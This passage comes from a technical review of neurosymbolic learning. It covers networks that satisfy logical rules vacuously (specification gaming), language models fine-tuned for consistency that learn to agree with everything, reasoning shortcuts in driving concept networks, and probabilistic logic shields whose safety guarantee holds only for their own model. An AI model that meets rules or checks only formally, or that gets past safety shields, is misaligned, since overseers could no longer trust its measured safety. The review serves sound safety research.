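Semantic loss and DeepProbLog failed in both studies. Li and colleagues' method recognised 97.7 percent of the 6s in their own study but none when tested by Takemura and Inoue, who worked from its published code.

The set-ups differ in training length and data, and either difference could matter. Li and colleagues trained for 60 passes through the data in batches of 128, which makes about 28,000 updates if they used all 60,000 MNIST training images. Takemura and Inoue trained for 5 passes through 10,000 examples in batches of 32, or about 1,600 updates. Li and colleagues say the dual variables converge gradually, so the shorter training may have stopped before they converged. Each of Takemura and Inoue's examples combined a labelled digit with an unlabelled 6 and its upside-down copy, so the rule applied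 only to 6s. Li and colleagues describe a rule that applies to inputs of every class.

The disagreement is good evidence that the remedy is fragile, but it doesn't show that the original result was wrong. Running the method for both training durations on both forms of the data would probably resolve the disagreement. Semantic loss and DeepProbLog are unlikely to have just needed more training, since the original study trained them for a long time.

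Takemura and Inoue attribute their method's success to its representation. Each output corresponds to one logical statement that must be nearly true or nearly false, so in their view the network can satisfy the rule only by classifying the digit. But "this is not a 9" is also a definite classification that satisfies the rule, and their network ruled out a 9 for 77.7 percent of the upside-down 6s, up from 33.0 percent without the rule. They acknowledge that NeurASP has the same one-to-one correspondence and recognised no 6s. The gradient may be a better explanation. Their matrix calculation is equivalent to Łukasiewicz's logic, which pushes equally hard on both parts of an implication, whereas semantic loss pushes less towards the 6 as the predicted probability of a 9 falls.

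DeepStochLog's result is also hard to interpret, because its program uses a different rule from DeepProbLog's. The DeepStochLog program converts a 9 in the upside-down image to a 6 and leaves every other reading unchanged. The DeepProbLog program lists every reading other than 9 as an acceptable alternative to recognising a 6. DeepStochLog may have succeeded because its designers wrote the rule without such a list.

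Neither success carried over well to the American mail. DeepStochLog recognised 56.6 percent of the 6s there, and the matrix method recognised 42.4 percent. In the mirror-image task, DeepStochLog recognised only 10.7 percent of the 9s and the matrix method only 19.4 percent.

### Gaming or missing information

Nobody deployed these networks and no policy acted on their output, but the results otherwise fit the definition of specification gaming. Training on the rule with DL2 raised the satisfaction score from 27.4 to 91.3 percent, while the intended behaviour, recognising 6s, stayed at zero. The two networks had the same architecture, optimiser and learning rate, so the rule almost certainly caused the difference. The rule is misspecified because a network can satisfy it equally well by changing its predictions about 9s or by learning to recognise 6s. Semantic loss fits the definition even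 better, because overall accuracy also fell, by 4 points in the original study and 12 in the rerun.

The network had enough information to do better, even though it never had a label for a 6. Li and colleagues' method learned the 6s from the same images, labels and rule.

Another objection is that an upside-down 6 isn't a 9, so a network that stops calling it one has become more accurate. This is partly right, and it makes the digit task an imperfect model for safety, because an obstacle is still an obstacle when the picture is upside down. But the network was supposed to learn about 6s from the rule, and it learned nothing about them.

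Some failures in these studies are plain rule violations rather than gaming. In the mirror-image task, DeepProbLog recognised no 9s but classified 69 percent of the upside-down 9s as 6s. It broke the rule for most of the 9s, and its satisfaction score would have shown that.

Li and colleagues got a related result when they trained networks to predict the shortest distance between points in a graph. The rules were that the distance from A to B equals the distance from B to A, and that a detour through a third point is never shorter. DL2 raised rule satisfaction from 43.9 to 65.3 percent, but the mean squared error of the predictions rose from 8.90 to 14.21. A network could satisfy both rules perfectly by predicting the same distance for every pair of points, though there is no evidence that this one was moving toward that solution. Li and colleagues found that the existing methods fitted the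 training graphs almost exactly and did badly on new ones, which suggests ordinary overfitting.

The digit experiments show that a network can satisfy a rule vacuously, even when training includes labels for the rule's condition. They give little evidence of how common this is, because Li and colleagues chose a task in which one class had no labels and a single rule had to replace them. The closest match in a safety setting is a perception network that trains together with the policy and has few labels for the situations that matter most.

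### More labels or more rules

One possible explanation for the problem is poor supervision, which a designer could address with more labels or better rules. For labels, the evidence mostly supports this. *Auto-Formalizing Neuro-Symbolic Predictors* (2026) added semantic loss to ordinary training on labelled data in 18 tasks, using rules written by language models. It scored predictions by F1, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls with both missed cases and false alarms. When the written rule was equivalent to the correct one, semantic loss changed F1 by 0.02 or less on average. The largest gain, of 0.11 to 0.15, was in Sudoku, where the rules are strict and the network trained without them rarely obeyed them.

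*A Pseudo-Semantic Loss for Autoregressive Models with Logical Constraints* (Ahmed, Chang and Van den Broeck, 2023) reports a similar result on a task where the rule clearly left out part of the goal. The network had to find the minimum-cost route across a map from the video game Warcraft, but the rule required only a connected path. All 10,000 training maps came with a correct route. Training on the rule raised the share of valid paths from 76.6 to 79.0 percent and the share of minimum-cost routes from 62.0 to 66.0 percent. The proportion of valid paths that were also minimum-cost rose slightly, from 81 to 84 percent, so the network did not neglect the goal to satisfy the rule.

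Labels on a rule's conclusion therefore seem to protect against vacuous satisfaction, because they penalize a wrong answer even when the rule is satisfied. But the averages above suggest that, with these labels, the rule adds little in most tasks. A designer who had labels for every dangerous situation would hardly need a written rule about them.

Better rules are a less certain remedy. Even if we add the converse of the digit rule, that an image of a 6 is a 9 when turned upside down, a network can satisfy both rules by never labelling an image a 6 or an upside-down image a 9. *Semantic Loss Functions for Neuro-Symbolic Structured Prediction* (Ahmed, Teso and colleagues, 2024) adds a term that favours concentrating probability on few of the outputs that satisfy the rule. This should discourage a network from spreading its probability over many answers, but the network can still put all of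 it on a wrong one, such as labelling an upside-down 6 a 5.

A more direct fix is to add the condition to the rule. "If P then Q, and P" is true only when P and Q are both true, so making P false no longer satisfies the rule. Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2024), in *Towards Logically Consistent Language Models via Probabilistic Reasoning*, did this after noting that semantic loss treats true and false conditions as equally valid when the conclusion is true. But the fix requires knowing that P is true in each case where it applies. For the missing 6s, that would mean labelling the upside-down images as 9s. The network could evade the labels that Li and colleagues kept because they were on other images.

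### Language models that learn implications

Calanzone and colleagues wanted a language model's answers to agree with each other. They asked it questions such as "Is a daffodil a flower?" and treated the probability of the answer "yes" as the probability that the statement was true. This let them compute semantic loss for rules such as "if a daffodil is a flower, it is mortal" and adjust the model's weights to reduce that loss.

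The facts and rules came from BeliefBank, a collection of statements about plants, animals and objects. The researchers trained Macaw-Large, a model with 770 million weights, on facts about 7 entities and tested it on facts about 85 others. They compared semantic loss with ordinary fine-tuning on the same labelled facts, most of which were conditions of rules.

| Macaw-Large | F1 on conditions | F1 on conclusions | Consistency with the rules |
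|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.52 | 0.90 | 0.83 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 0.13 | 0.01 | 0.72 |
| Semantic loss | 0.79 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

About 90 percent of the facts are false, and ordinary fine-tuning mostly taught the model to answer "false". Semantic loss improved every score. The results also include a reasonable check for vacuous satisfaction. The consistency score counts only the rules whose condition the model labels true, so a rule doesn't count as satisfied when the model labels its condition false. A model could still score well by labeling most conditions false and being consistent on the few that remain, but the F1 score for conditions rose from 0.52 to 0.79, the opposite of what happened to the upside-down 6s.

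Semantic loss no longer had an advantage on conditions when both methods had more labels, including some for conclusions. With a random 10 percent of all the training facts, F1 on conditions was 0.45 with semantic loss and 0.55 with ordinary fine-tuning. With 75 percent, it was 0.79 and 0.85. Pressure to reject conditions might explain this, but the differences are small, and semantic loss was far ahead with 5 percent of the facts.

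Calanzone, Teso and Vergari (2025), in *Logically Consistent Language Models via Neuro-Symbolic Integration*, then fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a Meta model with 7 billion weights. They trained one version on implications with the known condition added, another on the rule that a statement and its negation must get opposite answers, and a third on both. The scores below are averages over four wordings of the question.

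| LLaMA-2-7B | F1 on facts | Implication | Negation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning | 0.27 | 0.45 | 0.34 |
| Implications only | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.01 |
| Negation only | 0.22 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| Both | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.82 |

The version trained only on implications scored nearly perfectly on facts and implications. Yet it almost always failed to give opposite answers to a statement and its negation, such as "an albatross is a bird" and "an albatross is not a bird". Adding the known condition had stopped the model from satisfying rules by rejecting P. But "if P then Q" also holds whenever Q is true, so a model can satisfy it by agreeing with everything.

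A further test shows how hard vacuous satisfaction is to detect. The researchers gave the models 2,635 statements from EntailmentBank, a collection of short chains of reasoning, and measured how often a model accepted a step's premises but not its conclusion. When the allowed answers were "yes" and "no", the version trained on implications answered "yes" 2,557 times, never answered "no", and gave 78 invalid answers. Its consistency score was 0.99. Calanzone and colleagues took such scores as evidence that the training generalises to new rules of the same type.

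But every statement in that test is true, so a model that always agrees gets a perfect score. The version trained only on negation, without any implication rule, also scored 0.99, answering "yes" 2,538 times and never "no". When the allowed answers were "true" and "false", most of its answers were invalid and its score fell to between 0.03 and 0.05. The test evidently measures a model's tendency to agree at least as much as its logical consistency.

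A model can also score well by never affirming a statement. Calanzone and colleagues tested rules in reverse, such as whether something that isn't a living thing also isn't an organism. Under their scoring, the model breaks such a rule only by affirming a negated statement. With "right" and "wrong" as the allowed answers, LLaMA-2-7B scored 0.03 for facts and 0.97 for reversed rules before any fine-tuning. After training on negation alone, it scored 0.00 and 1.00. Across all four wordings, that training raised the average for reversed rules from 0.47 to 0.72, which the researchers count as a benefit. More than a third of the gain came from two wordings in which the model scored 0.00 for facts.

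Training on both kinds of rule gave the best overall balance. It raised the negation score to 0.82 but lowered the score for facts to 0.75, from 0.98 with training on implications alone. This partly supports using richer rules, since the negation rule counteracted indiscriminate agreement. However, the researchers had to know that the rule was missing before they could add it.

### A list of banned words

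The best evidence against gaming in a language model comes from an experiment with a very crude rule. Ahmed and colleagues applied their pseudo-semantic loss to the 124-million-weight version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model. The rule was that the output should contain no words from a list of profanities and slurs. A model could easily satisfy this rule and still be abusive.

Semantic loss assumes that a model's outputs are independent, but each word from a language model depends on the words before it. This makes computing the exact probability of even a simple rule intractable. The pseudo-semantic loss instead samples a sentence from the model and, for each position, computes the probability of every possible word with the rest of the sentence held fixed. It then treats the positions as independent and computes the probability that the rule holds for sentences close to the sample.

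The researchers combined this loss with an existing method, SGEAT, which fine-tunes a model on the least toxic of its own outputs. They tested the result on almost 100,000 prompts, with 25 continuations for each. Perspective API, an automated toxicity classifier that was not used in the rule, scored the continuations. The table shows how often at least one of the 25 was toxic.

| Model | All prompts (%) | Toxic prompts (%) |
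|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 34.1 | 67.3 |
| GPT-2, listed words blocked | 27.9 | 57.9 |
| SGEAT | 14.1 | 35.7 |
| SGEAT, listed words blocked | 10.7 | 27.1 |
| SGEAT and pseudo-semantic loss | 9.8 | 20.1 |

Training reduced toxicity, whereas a model that had gamed the list would have avoided the listed words and stayed just as toxic. Toxicity also fell further than when the researchers blocked the same words in SGEAT's output, so the model had learned to avoid some toxic text that the list doesn't cover. Perhaps the listed words tend to occur in hostile passages, and making the words less likely made the passages less likely too.

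The results don't show how often the listed words still appeared, so readers can't compare the modelled score with the measured one. The measured score also comes from another automated system. Ahmed and colleagues cite studies in which that system's ratings correlate strongly with human judgement, but they did not have people rate these outputs.

A model can avoid banned words vacuously by writing nothing. When Ahmed and colleagues tried NeuroLogic, a method that searches for fluent text satisfying a rule while the model is writing, it returned empty text at least 30 percent of the time on a random sample of the prompts. They also measured how well each trained model predicted ordinary web text. The pseudo-semantic loss did slightly better than SGEAT alone, whereas a model that had lost the ability to write would have done much worse.

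## Can a network satisfy the rules by changing what their terms mean?

A network can satisfy all the rules and get every training label right even though the terms in the rules have the wrong meanings inside the network. Researchers call this a reasoning shortcut. It is harder to notice than vacuous satisfaction, which usually causes visible errors, such as getting every 6 wrong.

### Three ways to read a 2

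Most research on shortcuts concerns systems with two parts. A network maps each input to concepts, such as the digits in two images, and fixed rules map the concepts to a label, such as the sum of the digits. The training data usually include the label but not the concepts, which are expensive to annotate.

Marconato, Morettin and colleagues (2026), in *Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI*, define a shortcut by comparing the true concepts with the ones the network reports. Let g be the true concepts in an input, α(g) the concepts that the network reports for it, and β the fixed rules. In the simplest case, where the network is certain of its readings, α is a reasoning shortcut if

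β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g that occurs in training, but α(g) ≠ g for some g.

MNIST-Half, a benchmark of handwritten digits from 0 to 4, is a small example. The training data contain only four sums: 0 + 0 = 0, 0 + 1 = 1, 2 + 3 = 5 and 2 + 4 = 6. The first two force the network to read 0 and 1 correctly. If it reads a 2 as some digit a, the other two force it to read a 3 as 5 − a and a 4 as 6 − a. All three readings must lie between 0 and 4, so a can be 2, 3 or 4.

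| Mapping | 2 read as | 3 read as | 4 read as | Answer for 3 + 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intended | 2 | 3 | 4 | 7 |
| First shortcut | 3 | 2 | 3 | 5 |
| Second shortcut | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

All three mappings get every training sum right. They differ only on sums that the training data leave out, such as 3 + 4.

### Red lights and pedestrians

The best-known safety example comes from BDD-OIA, a collection of dashcam images labelled with what the car may do. In a simplified version, the car must stop if there is a pedestrian or a red light, and may otherwise go. A network could output "red light" whenever either is present. The car would still stop whenever it should, so the training loss would be the same as for a network that distinguishes the two.

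Marconato and colleagues then imagine reusing the network in an ambulance. In an emergency, the ambulance may pass a red light as long as no pedestrians are in the road.

| True scene | Network reports | Ordinary rule | Emergency rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red light only | Red light | Stop (right) | Go (right) |
| Pedestrian only | Red light | Stop (right) | Go (wrong) |

The new rule is correct and the network has not changed, but the ambulance now drives towards the pedestrian. This is a thought experiment, and nobody has reported such an accident.

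Before the rule changed, the car behaved as its designers intended, so its measured safety was as good as its modelled safety. Marconato and colleagues accept that shortcuts do no harm if the only goal is to predict the right labels on the original task. The shortcut becomes dangerous when someone relies on the concepts for another purpose, such as formal verification. A proof that the car stops whenever the network classifies something as a pedestrian does not cover pedestrians that the network classifies as red lights.

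The survey also describes a policy that Umili and colleagues trained to collect a pickaxe and a gem before going to a door, while avoiding lava. The order of the two items doesn't matter, so a policy that swaps the concepts "pickaxe" and "gem" earns the same reward. Such swaps did not harm performance on a single task, but they can cause errors when the policy reuses the concepts in a task that treats the two items differently.

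### Correct rules and unlimited data

In the driving case, a network can satisfy the rules while misidentifying scenes, even though the rules are complete, and more examples would not fix this. With yes-or-no concepts for a pedestrian, a red light and a green light, there are eight possible scenes. The car may go only when the light is green and there is neither a red light nor a pedestrian. The other seven scenes all mean "stop", so a network can report any of them in place of any other and still give the correct label. That gives 7⁷ = 823,543 mappings from actual scenes to reported scenes with perfect labels, and only one of them identifies every scene correctly.

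This count assumes that all eight scenes appear in training. More images would only repeat these scenes, and every counted mapping gives the right answer for them, so more images could not distinguish the intended mapping from the rest. The ambiguity arises because the rule gives many scenes the same label. A rule that gave each scene its own label would have no shortcuts, but safety rules rarely do this because many different hazards call for the same response.

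More varied data helps when a shortcut depends on combinations missing from the training data. An image pair labelled 0 + 2 = 2 would rule out both shortcuts in MNIST-Half. If the training data include sums of all pairs of digits, and the network reads each image separately, only the intended mapping fits. A network that reads both images together can still fit the sums with a wrong mapping. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of a network that reports every pair summing to 10 as an 8 and a 2. The paper also notes that a shortcut is an optimum of the training loss, so ordinary gradient descent won't move the network away from it.

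### Symmetries in the rules

In *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning*, Takemura, Inoue and Nishino (2026) treat the rules as a constraint problem whose solutions are all the mappings that satisfy them. They trace shortcuts to symmetries, which are ways of relabelling the concepts that turn one solution into another.

In one example, four images show the digits 0, 1, 2 and 3. The rules require the first and last digits to add up to 3, and the middle two to do the same. A network that reads the 1 as a 2 and the 2 as a 1 still satisfies both rules. Even if the network must use each digit exactly once, eight mappings from images to digits satisfy them.

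A designer could look for shortcuts by swapping each pair of values and checking whether the rules still hold. Takemura and colleagues prove that ruling out shortcuts requires every swap to break the rules, but that this is not sufficient. Suppose three images show 0, 1 and 2, and the rules state that each digit is one more than the digit before it, with 2 followed by 0. Every swap of two values breaks the rules, but (1, 2, 0) and (2, 0, 1) satisfy them as well as (0, 1, 2) does. Fixing any one image to its correct digit removes both shortcuts.

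In MNIST-Half, the first shortcut maps images of both 2 and 4 to 3, and the second maps images of both 1 and 3 to 1. Requiring the network to use each digit for only one kind of image therefore eliminates both shortcuts without any labels.

Takemura and colleagues used a logic solver to search for shortcuts in eight benchmarks, then tried to remove them by fixing the meanings of concepts one at a time. They succeeded in seven, but SDD-OIA, a driving benchmark, kept at least 10,000 shortcuts whatever they tried. MNIST-Half needed one fixed concept. BDD-OIA needed all 21 of its concepts fixed, which left nothing for the rules to determine. However, they used only a few synthetic examples to represent the driving rules, so the full dataset may rule out some of the shortcuts they counted. Each search took about half a second or less, although it stopped after 10,000 mappings. Deciding whether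 a set of rules has no shortcuts is coNP-complete, so nobody knows a method that is fast for every set.

*Reasoning Shortcuts and Value Symmetries* (Xu, 2026) corrected this account within months. The account's central definition applies one relabelling to all the concepts, but many benchmarks mix types of concept, such as colours and sizes. Xu gives each concept its own relabelling. On a benchmark of coloured objects, the original definition, adapted to fit the benchmark, left 91 percent of the pairs of solutions unexplained by any symmetry, while Xu's version explained all of them.

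Xu also checked which shortcuts appear in trained networks. In 40,000 test cases of arithmetic on handwritten digits, the networks gave the right answer from the wrong digits 94 times. All 94 were products equal to zero, where a single 0 makes the other digit irrelevant. When Xu changed the arithmetic to make 7 behave like zero, the errors occurred with 7 instead. Symmetries accounted for about 70 percent of the errors. Twelve other answers also had possible shortcuts, but none of these occurred. Unrelated misreadings would have produced about two thirds of the 94 errors, so most of them may be random mistakes that happened to leave the answer correct. The number of possible shortcuts therefore doesn't reliably predict how often training produces them.

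### Adding rules to MNIST-Half

If shortcuts come from weak rules, adding rules should remove them. Takemura and Inoue tested this by adding up to three sums to MNIST-Half, along with matching training images. The first added sum, 0 + 2 = 2, is logically enough to rule out every mapping except the intended one. The table shows the percentage of test digits each system read correctly, averaged over ten runs.

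| System | Original four sums | With 0 + 2 = 2 | With 0 + 3 = 3 and 0 + 4 = 4 as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurASP, digit pairs listed | 41.1 | 97.4 | 99.3 |
| NeurASP, general addition rule | 41.0 | 41.1 | 99.5 |
| Matrix method | 41.1 | 68.3 | 99.5 |
| Semantic loss | 19.1 | 19.1 | 27.1 |
| Logic Tensor Networks | 19.1 | 19.1 | 19.1 |
| DeepProbLog | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

A shortcut would produce the 41 percent in the first column. Both shortcuts misread every 2, 3 and 4, and about 41 percent of the test images are 0s and 1s, which the original rules determine. NeurASP and the matrix method seem to have learned shortcuts at first and the intended digits once the rules were strong enough.

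Training may not find the solution to a set of rules even when only one exists. After one addition, NeurASP recovered when its program listed the allowed digit pairs, but not when the program stated addition as a general rule, although both versions had the same training images. The matrix method had only partly recovered at that point.

The other systems probably failed to learn the sums at all, rather than struggling to escape their initial shortcuts, as Takemura and Inoue conclude. Any network that confidently satisfied the original four sums would read the 0s and 1s correctly and score at least 41 percent. Logic Tensor Networks scored what a network would get by calling every image a 0, and DeepProbLog did far worse than guessing. Their results are therefore weak evidence about whether added rules would get them out of a shortcut.

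### Why a network becomes certain

When two mappings fit the data equally well, a well-calibrated system would express uncertainty about which is correct. Most neurosymbolic systems don't, partly because they treat concepts as independent, as semantic loss does.

*Neurosymbolic Reasoning Shortcuts under the Independence Assumption* (van Krieken, Minervini et al., 2025) demonstrates the effect with pairs of images, each showing a 0 or a 1. Each pair is labeled by whether its two digits differ. A network that reads every 0 as 1 and every 1 as 0 still gets all the labels right, so the task has one shortcut.

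Take a pair that shows 1 and then 0, with the label "different". Let p be the probability that the network gives to the first digit being 1, and q the probability that it gives to the second being 1. If the two are independent, the probability of the right label is

p(1 − q) + (1 − p)q.

A network with no basis for choosing between the two mappings should give probability 0.5 to (1, 0) and 0.5 to (0, 1), which makes each digit 1 with probability 0.5. But if the network predicts the digits independently, p = q = 0.5 also gives probability 0.25 to each of (0, 0) and (1, 1), where the digits are the same. The right label then gets a probability of only 0.5, and the loss is −ln 0.5 ≈ 0.69. The loss reaches zero only at p = 1, q = 0 or at p = 0, q = 1, so training penalizes uncertainty about the mapping.

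Small differences in the initial values of p and q can decide the outcome. The slope of the probability is 1 − 2q with respect to p, and 1 − 2p with respect to q. At p = 0.6 and q = 0.4, these are 0.2 and −0.2, so training pushes p toward 1 and q toward 0, and the network learns to read the digits correctly. At p = 0.4 and q = 0.6, the signs reverse, and the network learns to read each digit as the other. Van Krieken and colleagues trained 20 networks on this task. All 20 learned to predict the labels, but 11 had swapped the digits.

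The researchers then trained a network with a separate output for each of the four possible pairs, using a loss that favours equal probabilities for all the pairs that fit the label. It predicted the labels correctly and gave about 0.5 to each valid pair. Both changes were necessary, because even networks that can represent the uncertainty tend to make near-certain predictions under the usual loss, and a network with independent digits learned nothing useful under the new one. Listing every combination also takes much more computation as concepts are added, since 20 yes-or-no concepts have over a million combinations.

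The car's network would then assign a probability near zero to a pedestrian being present, so a shield that relied on its readings would not detect the confusion.

### Labels, prototypes and ensembles

The most direct remedy is to label some of the concepts. The number of labels needed depends on the rules. In the puzzle with four images and eight solutions, two well-chosen labels are enough if each label fixes the meaning of its concept in every image. But a flexible network can memorize the labelled images and keep the shortcut on the others. Marconato and colleagues warn that, in the worst case, the labels must cover every combination of concepts. In their overview of published results, concept labels removed all the shortcuts in three groups of artificial benchmarks but not in BDD-OIA. Large pretrained models could supply labels more cheaply, but they sometimes misidentify basic concepts.

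Prototypes need far fewer labels. Andolfi and Giunchiglia (2025), in *Right for the Right Reasons*, use a network that turns each image into a point in space. The prototype for a concept is the average of the points for its labelled examples. The probability of concept c for an image at point z depends on its distance from each prototype:

p(c) = exp(−‖z − prototype of c‖²) / Σ exp(−‖z − prototype of c′‖²)

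The sum runs over all the concepts c′ that compete with c. When the rules push an unlabelled image towards a different concept, the push is stronger the closer the image already is to that concept's prototype. In an ordinary network trained with semantic loss, an image of a dog might produce equally strong pushes on the outputs for dog, cat, duck and shark. In Andolfi and Giunchiglia's worked example with prototypes, the push on "dog" is about 2.0 and the push on "shark" is 0.0005, because the image is close to the labelled dogs and far from the labelled sharks.

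With one labelled example per concept, prototypes raised DeepProbLog's F1 score for concepts from 4 to 96 percent on MNIST-EvenOdd, another benchmark with a restricted set of digit sums. On Kand-Logic, which uses patterns of coloured shapes, the score rose from 25 to 94 percent. The method depends on images of the same concept forming a cluster, which is plausible for digits but less so for pedestrians in a crowded street. Prototypes also improved the concepts on BDD-OIA, but Marconato and colleagues report that they did not remove all of its shortcuts.

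Other remedies need no concept labels. In the same-or-different task, having the network read each image separately instead of both together reduces the number of shortcuts from 15 to one, the swap. In traffic, this requires isolating each object first, and the object detector can make mistakes. A designer can also train the network on a second task that uses the same concepts. In a small example with the digits 2 to 5, Marconato and colleagues show that learning products as well as sums rules out every shortcut, whereas learning sums and which digit is larger does not. This approach requires a second set of labels, and a suitable task for driving may be hard to find.

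When none of this is practical, an ensemble can at least expose the ambiguity. The bears method trains several concept networks to learn different mappings that all give the right labels. One network might label pedestrians as red lights, and another the reverse. Averaging their outputs gives uncertain readings for both concepts but a confident reading for green lights, which all the networks identify the same way. Five to ten networks are enough in practice, so the main drawback is having to train and run that many.

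The shortcut remains, but the designer knows to use the labelling budget on pedestrians and red lights. Agreement among the networks is weaker evidence than disagreement, because they may all have learned the same wrong mapping.

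## How does a probabilistic logic shield change a policy, and what does it guarantee?

The networks in the digit and driving experiments only labelled images. A probabilistic logic shield connects such a network to a policy that chooses actions. It uses written rules to compute how safe each action is, then makes the safer actions more likely. Yang and colleagues, who introduced the method, proved that the shield never makes a policy less safe in any state, as measured by the shield's own model of safety. A shield can meet this guarantee and still cause more crashes, because its model may be wrong.

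### Facts, rules and possible worlds

Yang and colleagues write their shields in ProbLog, a programming language that adds probabilities to logic. A ProbLog program consists of facts and rules. The fact `0.8::obstacle(front)` is true with probability 0.8, independently of every other fact. The rule `crash :- obstacle(front), act(accelerate)` means the car crashes if there is an obstacle in front and it accelerates. Rules can have probabilities too, so adding `0.9::` before this one means accelerating towards an obstacle causes a crash nine times out of ten.

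A possible world fixes one outcome for everything that is uncertain. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of those outcomes, and the probability of a query, such as "crash", is the sum of the probabilities of the worlds where the rules make it true. If the car accelerates, it is uncertain whether there is an obstacle in front and whether accelerating towards it would cause a crash.

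| Obstacle in front | Accelerating towards it would cause a crash | Probability | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | Crash |
| Yes | No | 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 | Safe |
| No | Yes | 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18 | Safe |
| No | No | 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.02 | Safe |

Accelerating is therefore safe with probability 0.28. Semantic loss uses the same kind of sum.

The program represents the policy as a choice between actions, exactly one of which happens. With five actions, three possible obstacles and three uncertain rules, the full car example has 5 × 8 × 8 = 320 possible worlds. ProbLog avoids listing them by compiling the program into an arithmetic circuit, as with semantic loss, but the circuit can still grow exponentially with the program's size.

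### Reweighting the actions

In the example, the perception network assigns probability 0.8 to an obstacle in front, 0.2 to one on the left and 0.5 to one on the right. According to Yang's explanation in AIhub's *#IJCAI2023 distinguished paper* (2023), turning towards an obstacle causes a crash with probability 0.4. Turning right is therefore safe with probability 1 − 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.8.

| Action | Base policy | Modelled safety of the action | Shielded policy |
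|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Accelerate | 0.50 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Brake | 0.10 | 1.00 | 0.17 |
| Turn left | 0.10 | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Turn right | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0.27 |

The base policy is the one that the network proposes. Its modelled safety in a state s is the average safety of its actions, weighted by how often it takes them:

P_π(safe | s) = Σₐ π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a)

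Here that is 0.592. The shield multiplies the probability of each action by its safety and divides by this average:

π⁺(a | s) = π(a | s) × P(safe | s, a) / P_π(safe | s)

By Bayes' rule, the result is the probability that the car took action a, given that the outcome was safe. The shielded policy has a modelled safety of 0.763.

The shield compares each action's safety with the base policy's average, so it can make a risky action more likely. For example, turning right has a 20 percent chance of causing a crash, but the shield raises its probability from 0.20 to 0.27 because the base policy is more dangerous overall. The shield also can't introduce an action that the base policy never takes. *Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning* (Debot, Venturato and colleagues, 2025) gives an example from a game with lava, where moving up is perfectly safe but the shielded policy never does it because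 the base policy gives it a probability of zero.

A traditional shield would round the sensor readings to 0 or 1, treat the obstacle in front as certain, and reject acceleration every time. The probabilistic shield lets the car accelerate about a quarter of the time.

### Training through the shield

Yang and colleagues train their policies with policy gradients, a common form of reinforcement learning. The basic update is the average of Ψ × ∇ log π(a | s) over the actions taken, where Ψ estimates how well things went after the action and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights.

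With a traditional shield, the car acts on the shielded policy, but this update adjusts the base policy as if it had chosen those actions without the shield. The base policy learns nothing from the rejections, and training may never find the best safe policy. Goodall and Belardinelli (2024), in *Leveraging Approximate Model-based Shielding for Probabilistic Safety Guarantees in Continuous Environments*, describe a case where the policy keeps steering into an unsafe region and the shield keeps braking. They suspected that such conflicts made their agents' rewards erratic, and one of their remedies was a penalty modelled on Yang and colleagues' method.

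Yang and colleagues instead replace π with π⁺ in the update, so training adjusts the policy that drives. The shield must be differentiable because the gradient has to pass through the reweighting to reach the network.

The same gradient can also undo the reweighting. Policy networks usually give each action a score and make its probability proportional to e raised to that score. For such a network, shielding is equivalent to adding ln P(safe | s, a) to each action's score, which lowers the score for accelerating by 1.27. If accelerating earns enough reward, training can raise the score by 1.27 and cancel the effect. If the car can only accelerate or brake, and braking is perfectly safe, a base policy that accelerates 99 percent of the time still accelerates 97 percent of the time after shielding. The shield can permanently block an action only if the action's modelled safety is exactly zero.

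Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the shielded gradient can encourage actions that are unsafe but rewarding. They therefore add a safety loss, −log P_π⁺(safe | s), which is semantic loss applied to the shielded policy. In the car example it is −ln 0.763, or 0.27. The full update is the average over episodes of

Σₜ [ Ψₜ ∇ log π⁺(aₜ | sₜ) + α ∇ log P_π⁺(safe | sₜ) ]

where α sets the weight of the safety loss. (The published formula has a minus sign before α, which would make training lower modelled safety, but the text clearly describes a penalty for unsafe policies.) A large enough reward can still outweigh a modelled risk, but the fall in modelled safety would show it, so this isn't gaming.

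### A guarantee about modelled safety

The first guarantee is that P_π⁺(safe | s) ≥ P_π(safe | s) for every state s and every base policy π. To prove this, let X be the modelled safety of an action drawn from the base policy. The base policy's modelled safety is the average of X, E[X]. Shielding multiplies each action's probability by X / E[X], so the shielded policy's modelled safety is E[X²] / E[X]. The variance of X, E[X²] − E[X]², is never negative, so E[X²] / E[X] is at least E[X].

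The proof also shows that the improvement equals the variance of X divided by its average. In the car example, this is 0.101 / 0.592 = 0.171, which is the rise from 0.592 to 0.763. If all the actions are equally dangerous, the variance is zero and the shield changes nothing.

Every probability in the proof comes from the ProbLog program, so the guarantee can hold even when the shield makes the policy less safe in the world. Suppose the road ahead of the car is clear, but another car is alongside on the right. Turning right is then certain to cause a crash, and every other action is safe. The base policy turns right 20 percent of the time, so its measured safety is 0.80. The shield raises the probability of turning right to 27 percent, which lowers measured safety to 0.73, while modelled safety rises from 0.59 to 0.76, as guaranteed. This is misspecification but not yet gaming, because training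 played no part in it.

A shield's program can define "safe" to mean anything. For example, Chatterji and Acar (2024), in *Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, wrote a shield for players in a coordination game. It counts an action as safe to the extent that the action keeps the player close to a strategy computed in advance. They proved that several shielded agents are together at least as safe as the same agents without shields, but they defined safety in terms of the shields' own probabilities.

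### One step at a time

The guarantee also covers only one state at a time, so a shield can make a policy less safe overall even if every probability is correct. Suppose a car can swerve, which has a 50 percent chance of causing a crash but otherwise leads to a clear road. It can also go straight, which is safe now but leads to a dead end where every action has a 90 percent chance of causing a crash. A base policy that chooses each option half the time avoids a crash 30 percent of the time. A shield that looks one step ahead makes going straight twice as likely as swerving, which lowers the chance of avoiding a crash to 23 percent. The shield can't help in the dead end because all the actions there are equally dangerous.

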